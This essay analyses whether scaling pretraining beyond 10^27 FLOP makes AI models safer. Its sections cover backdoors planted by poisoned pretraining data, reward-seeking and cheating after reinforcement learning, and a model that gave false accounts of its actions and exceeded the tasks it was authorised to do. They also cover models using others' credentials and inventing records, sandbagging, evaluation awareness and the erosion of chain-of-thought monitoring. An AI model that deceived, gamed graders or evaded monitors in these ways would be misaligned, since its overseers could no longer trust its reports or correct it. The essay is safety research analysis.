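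Gibberish is also a fairly harmless result, which Souly and colleagues chose because they could measure it without any post-training. In a second experiment, they continued pretraining an existing model so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. Success again depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly on their share of the data, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They later poisoned safety training data so that the model answered harmful requests only when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again determined success.

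Long post-training may remove some of these faults, but a developer can't count on noticing them first, because a few hundred documents have no measurable effect on the loss and ordinary tests don't contain the trigger. Among faults with good evidence, this is the clearest example of one that more pretraining doesn't fix and makes harder to find.

### Consistent errors and random errors

A model that fails may make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines which kind of failure is more common as models grow. This matters because the best-known worry about advanced AI is that it will competently pursue a wrong goal, which requires consistent behaviour.

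They use a standard way of splitting up errors:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Suppose that a purchasing agent should order 100 boxes. If it orders 90 every time, the squared error is 100, and all of it is bias. If it orders 90 half the time and 110 the other half, the average order is correct and the squared error is still 100, but now all of it is variance. Incoherence is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. (For multiple-choice questions, the team uses an equivalent formula based on the probability of each option.)

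The team asked models each question at least 30 times and compared models of different sizes within Qwen3, an open model family with up to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard MMLU questions. On easy questions, their remaining errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy.

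Incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise with model size even as models become less erratic, if their consistent errors shrink faster. For example, if bias² falls from 100 to 25 and variance from 100 to 50, total error falls from 200 to 75 while incoherence rises from 50% to 67%.

Task length had a clearer effect than model size. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took while repairing software, the more random its failures were. This pattern held even among answers to the same question, so it wasn't only because harder questions take longer. When the team split each question's answers into those with more and less reasoning than usual, the longer ones were much less consistent, with almost the same accuracy.

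A small artificial experiment gives one possible reason. Hägele and colleagues trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

Random errors are easier to deal with than bias, at least in principle. Averaging ten answers from o4-mini cut the variance to about a tenth and left the bias unchanged. But an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it can't undo, such as deleting the wrong file.

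Hägele's team concludes that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence. The models in the size comparison were small, and consistently giving a wrong exam answer isn't the same as pursuing a wrong goal. More importantly, the tasks had clear right answers, so the models had no flawed objective to pursue. Rewarding the wrong thing is a problem in reinforcement learning, and the team itself warns that if training does this, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as other errors shrink.

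### Misalignment scores by model size

Anthropic's own tests suggest that larger models behave better. IT之家 reports that Kaplan, in his December 2026 reply to OpenAI, cited the following scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better:

| Model, from smallest to largest | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The scores come from an automated audit in which an AI investigator tests the model in different scenarios. In April 2026, the audit ran 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview. A companion page, *Automated Behavioral Audit*, gives the scale as 1 to 10. If the audit still uses that scale, Fable's score is 24% closer to the best possible score than Haiku's.

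Mythos Preview scored about 1.4 in April, far better than any of the four newer models. Anthropic has probably made the audit harder since then, so scores are comparable only within one version of the audit. The pattern also fails in the previous generation. Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved better than Mythos 5, apparently a larger model, and later rated Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Opus 5. A few months of post-training work can evidently outweigh a difference in size.

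Kaplan adds that evaluation awareness complicates the trend. Suppose two models misbehave in 10% of the scenarios they take to be real and never in those they recognise as tests. If the small model recognises 20% of the scenarios and the large one 40%, their measured rates are 8% and 6%. The large model's rate is a quarter lower, even though both models misbehave equally often when they take a scenario to be real. Anthropic withheld some results for Haiku 4.5 because of this problem, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes.

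The effect can also go the other way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about being tested obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so a ranking like Anthropic's is probably somewhat informative. But the half-point difference between Anthropic's smallest and largest models is too small to support a forecast for 10^27 FLOP.

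### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, calling it the most intelligent and most aligned model in the world. By the end of the month, the company had shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests, it gave a false account of what it had done. It also went beyond the tasks testers had authorised without checking back. Free Press Journal's *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* reports that it did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI didn't name.

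Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that GPT-6.1 Astra had become less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up on difficult tasks. A more persistent agent finishes more work, but it may also try to get past obstacles that are there to stop it. The same article reports that AISI had found a similar problem in GPT-6 Astra, which was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on a simulated software supply chain.

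So behaviour can get worse from one model to the next even when the developer is trying to improve it. Pretraining isn't necessarily the cause. OpenAI hasn't published the compute or loss of GPT-6.1 Astra, and developers set the balance between persistence and caution mainly in post-training. Scale also seems an unlikely cause, given the next release. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest loss of any model OpenAI has released, and it cheated only 0.8% of the time in Gray Swan's test of 25 scenarios, less than any other model, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a different fault, but one closely related to cheating.

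### Faults from reinforcement learning

Separating the effect of reinforcement learning from that of pretraining requires models that share a base model but differ in how much reinforcement learning they received. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by a team from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, used copies of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was aimed at capability and included no safety training.

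Højmark's team was looking for reward-seeking, in which a model does whatever it believes the grader (the automated process that scores its attempts) will reward. This is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves identically to a model that follows the developers' wishes. The team therefore made two copies of each saved model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

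| Point in the run | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model unaffected by the grader's supposed preference would show no difference. The base model was the same throughout, so more pretraining can't explain the increase. The team also tested coding-style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 coding evaluations. The models increasingly followed the grader's preference, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed little. A second experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. After training that encouraged it to cheat on tests, its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference rose from 33 to 86 points.

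The evidence is limited because it covers one run, the trend was stronger on some evaluations than on others, and a released model would also have had safety training. Both sets of documents also made the early copies break promises much less often than before, probably because the documents discussed honesty so much. Still, the late copies' behaviour is a consistent error of a kind that Hägele's exam questions couldn't reveal. Højmark and colleagues also warn that safety training may not remove it. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the safety grader rewards gets the highest score, so training has nothing to correct.

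Results from Gray Swan's cheating test are consistent with a large role for training methods. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and its smaller Opus 5.5 both had a cheating rate of 4.1%, so size made no visible difference between them. Rates varied much more across developers, from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, almost eighty times the lowest rate, UA.News reports.

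Pretraining itself can contribute to some failures. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) studied 255 models that had only been pretrained, using 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP. Behaviours related to gaining capability and influence increased with pretraining, but adversarial ones did not. The largest of these models used a ten-millionth of 10^27 FLOP, so the result is at most weak evidence about models at that scale.

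A better base model may also make reinforcement learning more likely to go wrong. Højmark's team argues that a model that better understands its own situation can discover reward-seeking more easily, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning. The arithmetic for hard problems also applies here. If a base model finds a flaw in the grader once in a million attempts, training will almost never reinforce exploiting it. With ten times the pretraining compute, the model might find the flaw about 60 times as often, and a long training run would then reinforce the exploit many times.

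But the larger model also solves the real task more often, and when it does, it has less to gain by cheating. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task and on how well the developer has checked the grader. Researchers could find out by training two base models of different sizes with the same reinforcement learning and repeating Højmark's test on both.

According to IT之家, Kaplan argues against limiting pretraining alone because doing so could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where flawed rewards can directly teach a model to chase scores. If he is right, a developer that stays at 10^26 FLOP and compensates with more reinforcement learning could end up with a worse-behaved model than a developer that trains a larger base model.

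### Fewer failures, more harm

A failure rate is the share of actions that go wrong. The harm that people suffer also depends on how many actions the model takes and how much damage each failure does:

total harm = actions × failure rate × average harm per failure

All three numbers change when a better model arrives. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* found that weekly requests per active business user to its frontier reasoning models grew by a factor of 3.5 between 20 April and 22 November 2026. The failure rate per request had to fall by 71% over those seven months to keep the number of failures per user constant.

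Suppose that a company replaces a model that cheats 4.1% of the time with one that cheats 0.8% of the time, the rates that Gray Swan found for Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Use grows 3.5 times, and the company gives the new model more important work. The other figures in the table are invented:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to cheat per day | 100,000 | 350,000 |
| Failure rate | 4.1% | 0.8% |
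| Failures per day | 4,100 | 2,800 |
| Average cost of a failure | $10 | $50 |
| Total cost per day | $41,000 | $140,000 |

The new model is five times as reliable as the old one and fails less often overall, but its failures cost the company more than three times as much in total. The new model would do less harm than the old one only if its average failure cost less than about $15.

Longer tasks have a similar effect. Assuming that failures are independent, a model that takes 20 actions per task and gets 1% of them wrong will have at least one failure in 18% of tasks. A successor that takes 1,000 actions per task and gets only 0.1% wrong will have at least one in 63% of tasks. A user who judges by whole tasks would find the successor less reliable.

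So far, most failures have done modest damage. *Your AIs don't do what you want* collects more than 3,000 real examples of models cheating to get a reward, the worst of which cost thousands of dollars. It argues that the losses are small only because people give models small tasks. A collection of failures can't show how common they are, but within that limit the argument is sound. An agent that disregards a safeguard does much more damage when it controls a bank's payments than when it controls a test file.

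An average can also hide the failures that matter most. If 2,799 of the day's 2,800 failures are harmless and one costs $1 million, the average cost is $357 per failure, and the failure rate doesn't reflect the large loss at all. Developers have to estimate the risk of such rare failures from tests that are too small to contain them. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors* describes a method that extrapolates, for example, from 900 queries to 90,000. For requests for dangerous information, 86% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Forecasts with that margin of error are useful, but a forecast of one disaster a year could mean anything from one every ten years to ten every year.

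Anthropic's assessments have moved in the direction the formula suggests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later report, notes that the company's rating had risen from "very low" to "low". Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 on the behavioural audit, but a model that behaves better on average can still be riskier if its rare failures can do more damage.

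If the first model above 10^27 FLOP took ten times as many actions as its predecessor and each failure did ten times the damage, its failure rate would have to fall by 99% to keep total harm the same. If ten times the compute reduced failures by 30%, in line with the reducible loss, a 99% reduction would take 13 tenfold increases in compute. Post-training would therefore have to supply nearly all of the improvement. That may be possible, since the gap between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's cheating test is already almost 99%.

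## Whether testing and monitoring keep up

Developers can only correct the faults they find, whether by testing a model before release or monitoring it afterwards, and both have become harder as models have improved. The best-known test of long tasks can no longer set an upper limit on what the strongest models can do, and models can often tell a test from real use. Stronger base models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes it less effective to monitor their written reasoning, as developers have relied on doing. More pretraining contributes directly to this problem. In October 2026 METR still judged the risk from Anthropic's models to be low, but mainly because their capabilities were limited, and a larger run would weaken that reason first.

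### A test that ran out of hard tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced a measure that METR calls the time horizon. It is the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, at which a model succeeds half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the model works. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

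METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR has over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. The model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 that was 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks about that long, GPT-5 succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

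Claude Mythos Preview failed too few of METR's tasks for METR to measure its time horizon reliably. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that the horizon was "at least" 16 hours. When METR added the result to its page in May 2026, it also added a notice that its tasks can't give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose that METR had ten tasks of about 16 hours each, and that a model's odds of success halve whenever the length of a task doubles. The horizon is then 16 hours multiplied by the odds on those ten tasks:

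| Tasks solved out of ten | Odds of success | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 to 1 | 16 hours |
| 7 | 2.3 to 1 | 37 hours |
| 8 | 4 to 1 | 64 hours |
| 9 | 9 to 1 | 144 hours |
| 10 | No failures | No upper limit |

Going from eight successes to nine on ten long tasks could be luck, yet it adds two working weeks to the measured horizon. Shorter tasks don't help much, because a model with either horizon would complete 98 or 99% of one-hour tasks. If ten times the compute cut errors by 30%, a model that solved 80% of the long tasks would instead solve 86%. Its horizon would grow from 64 to 98 hours, but ten tasks are far too few to detect the change.

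Longer tasks would fix this but would take a lot of expert time. If three experts each attempted 100 tasks of 200 hours, they would need 60,000 hours, or about 30 years of full-time work. In a LessWrong discussion, *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, someone replying from METR's side concedes that the shortage of long tasks is a "real problem" and already affected Claude Opus 4.6. A comment in the same discussion lists cheaper methods, such as using AI judges to estimate how hard a task is. Many of these wouldn't give a result in human hours, so METR might be able to tell that a model speeds up research tenfold without knowing whether its horizon is above 200 hours.

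The horizon may also overstate what models can do, because the tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. METR finds that agents do much worse when people judge the work as a whole. So a model with a 16-hour horizon falls some way short of being able to do two days of an experienced employee's job.

But the missing upper limit matters more for safety. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that developers justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk is below some limit. Failure on a fair test supports that argument, while a near-perfect score shows only that the model can do at least that much. The post suggests testing models on unsolved problems instead. That would leave room for scores to rise, but nobody knows how hard an unsolved problem is until someone solves it, so a model's failure on one is weak evidence about what else it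 can do.

### Telling a test from real use

Even a sufficiently hard test can mislead if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and they often look for it with a probe, a simple formula that computes a single score from the numbers inside the model as it reads a prompt. They fit the formula to prompts from tests and from ordinary use, then check whether it separates new prompts of the two kinds. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random test prompt scores higher than a random ordinary one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

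Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, probed 15 open models from four families, with 270 million to 70 billion parameters. The distance between the AUROC and 0.5 (chance level) grew with model size roughly as a power law. They propose using this law to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models.

The result is too weak to support that proposal. The distance can't exceed 0.5, so the power law has to flatten somewhere. If the distance were 0.2 at 7 billion parameters and 0.4 at 70 billion, the same law would give an impossible 0.8 at 700 billion. A probe also shows only that the information is present in the model, and the model may not use it. Test prompts often have a different format from ordinary ones, such as numbered options, so the probe may partly be detecting the format.

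*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) addresses some of these gaps using six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. It probes the models and examines whether they mention being tested, whether recognizing a test changes what they write, and how this recognition develops from the base model to the finished reasoning model. In all six, a probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. That is clearly better than chance, but a probe at 0.7 would still misrank three in ten pairs of test and non-test prompts. The study cites Chaudhary's result for the claim that awareness grows with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) indicates that the distinction sits at different depths in models of different sizes, so with a probe at a fixed depth, a shift in location could look like a change in strength.

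A dense model trained with 10^27 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter would be about 40 times as large as the largest model Chaudhary's team probed. OpenAI's experience with its own models is a better reason to expect models to recognize tests more often at that scale. As its models improved, they got better at spotting synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seemed designed to test them. A scenario that looked realistic to one generation could be obviously artificial to the next. OpenAI therefore has to keep rebuilding its tests and can't assume that a good score on an old one still means what it did.

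Models don't always behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI found that some models obeyed warnings more often in real use than in tests, and its experiments suggest that this is partly because of what the models think the tests measure. For example, a model that concludes a test measures persistence may treat a warning as another obstacle. Developers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests.

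OpenAI has tried to make tests harder for models to recognise by taking real conversations, removing identifying details, and letting a new model continue them. When a task uses tools, another language model has to invent the tools' replies, and mistakes in those replies can still reveal that it is a test. OpenAI also runs auditing agents that repeatedly change a scenario in search of bad behaviour, and these agents have caught models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones.

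The remaining option is to monitor models doing real work, where there is no test for them to recognise. But rare failures take a long time to appear. Even 3 million tasks without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about one in a million, assuming the monitor would have noticed a failure. OpenAI adds that a model's behaviour when its researchers use it may not reliably indicate how it behaves elsewhere.

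### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

To monitor models doing real work, developers have relied partly on reading what the models write while they reason. An ordinary language model passes each token once through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how much reasoning it can do before producing the next token. It can reason further by writing down intermediate results and continuing from them. This text, called a chain of thought, therefore reveals part of the reasoning, and a second model can search it for signs of a harmful plan.

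How much a monitor can learn from a model's chain of thought is hard to measure directly. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, used two indirect measures: how well a model reasons without writing a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. They found that a lower pretraining loss and some changes to a model's design improve reasoning without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase control over the chain of thought. Both measures are imperfect, but based on the two together, the team expected models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

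The first of those findings makes this a problem for larger pretraining runs in particular. Suppose a harmful plan takes 20 steps of reasoning and a model can do five without writing anything. It has to write down at least three intermediate results, each of which gives a monitor a chance to detect the plan. A successor that can do all 20 steps unaided doesn't have to write down any. Even if the model's ability grew smoothly, the monitor can no longer count on seeing any of that plan once the model reaches 20 steps.

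draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that the two go together. A correlation could arise merely because newer models are better at everything, though OpenAI's finding and the mechanism both make a causal link likely. The post also cites a report that GPT-6 Astra is a "looped" model, which runs a token through the same layers several times. Such a design would allow more reasoning between written tokens without a larger model. draganover wants every developer to publish time horizons for models that write no reasoning, alongside their pretraining losses. OpenAI has already done so.

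According to IT之家, Anthropic's Kaplan concedes that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning internally without showing it in the text. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when asked to. But he thinks developers can make monitoring models more capable in proportion to the models they monitor, and so keep track of specific misconduct such as escaping from an isolated test environment or tampering with an evaluation.

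Kaplan's answer is reasonable for misconduct that leaves visible traces. A monitor that checks a model's actions can detect a deleted log whether or not the model wrote about deleting it. But it detects the deletion only afterwards, which may be too late if nobody can undo it. The answer is weaker for harm that involves no single suspicious act. Anthropic's own threat list includes "diffuse sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does slightly worse work across many tasks. A stronger monitor might detect this by redoing some of the work, but the developer would then have to trust the monitor, which is also a large model with much the same training.

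### Why METR judged the risk to be low

Anthropic published its list of threats in August 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims to argue that misalignment is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm unnoticed. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit some of the remaining danger. The assessment covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

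Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought.

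The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it removed nothing. Still, the reviewers saw more than the public did, and what they saw made them less confident in the monitoring.

Their reasoning can't simply carry over to a more capable model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned, that such a model would have a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and that safeguards would fail half the time. The risk is 0.05%. If a successor has a 50% chance of being able to cause one and the other two numbers stay the same, the risk is 2.5%, fifty times as high. To keep the risk at 0.05%, better alignment or better safeguards would have to cut it by a factor of fifty.

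The developer would also need to know when the model had gained the capability. Anthropic concedes in its list of limitations that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks. If a model recognises a capability test and deliberately underperforms, the reason for calling it safe is false, but the test results still appear to support it.

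METR had a related difficulty with the report's section on AI that does AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But it thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, even though it had far more internal data for this review. Such judgments also go out of date quickly at Anthropic, whose pace has roughly doubled by METR's estimate.

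### A limit on loss

In his November essay for OpenAI, Pachocki proposed that developers commit to common limits in case capabilities outrun the means of checking them. The limits would be based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and developers wouldn't cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He expects the main methods of checking alignment to get worse as loss approaches 0.70, and models to recognise both tests and training more often.

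Loss has advantages for this purpose. Benchmarks from the time of GPT-2 were of little use by GPT-4, but loss has stayed informative. Developers measure it by checking the base model's predictions of ordinary text, so the model has no test scenario to recognise. A limit on loss would also remain effective for longer than a limit on compute as training methods improve. A developer whose method became ten times as efficient could stay under a cap of 10^27 FLOP and still train a model that would once have taken 10^28. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes makes much the same case for preferring loss to compute, though he doubts that loss is quite the right measure.

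Kaplan shares the goal of avoiding AI that improves itself without human oversight, and he calls loss an excellent research tool. But he objects to using loss as the limit because it doesn't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning and would push developers to do more of that training, which he considers riskier.

He also warns that developers could manipulate the reported loss, citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it. Developers now want the lowest loss they can get, but under a limit they would want to report a high one. A model with a loss of 0.69 would score 0.72 if its token list packed 5% more text into each token. Microsoft AI's Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte of text instead, which would prevent this. But a developer could still leave most code out of pretraining, report a poor score on a test of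 code, and teach the model to program afterwards.

Kaplan prefers a combination of other measures, which IT之家 lists. Each has its own weakness:

| Kaplan's alternative | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks of the finished model, such as the Capabilities Index | The best models reach the top of the scale |
| Direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring | The model may recognise the test |
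| Tracking how much AI speeds up AI research | METR found the causes hard to separate, even with internal data |
| Outside auditors based inside the company | They depend on the access that the company gives them |
| A delay before using a new model to build the next | Outsiders can't easily check that the company kept to it |

According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, and it wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches objects that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research. Fourteen days is also too short for some evaluations. METR usually needs at least a week or two for one time-horizon evaluation, and its study of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, which would fit into 90 days.

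The two proposals are closer than they appear in the public argument. Pachocki lists the missing reinforcement learning as one weakness of his own measure and asks for "other measurements" alongside it, while Kaplan says that a complete system would need to make up for the drawbacks of loss. Using both kinds of measure makes sense because loss misses what post-training adds, while tests of the finished model miss whatever it conceals or does too well for the test to measure. A developer could set a limit on each measure and stop at whichever it reached first.

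Neither of them has settled what would let a developer resume. Suppose a developer planted 300 cases of known misconduct and its new monitor caught them all. That would show, with 95% confidence, that the monitor catches at least 99% of misconduct of that kind. The result would show much less about kinds of misconduct nobody had thought to plant, or about a model that could tell the planted cases from real ones. PYMNTS notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured, however, OpenAI's loss would reach 0.70 in spring 2027.
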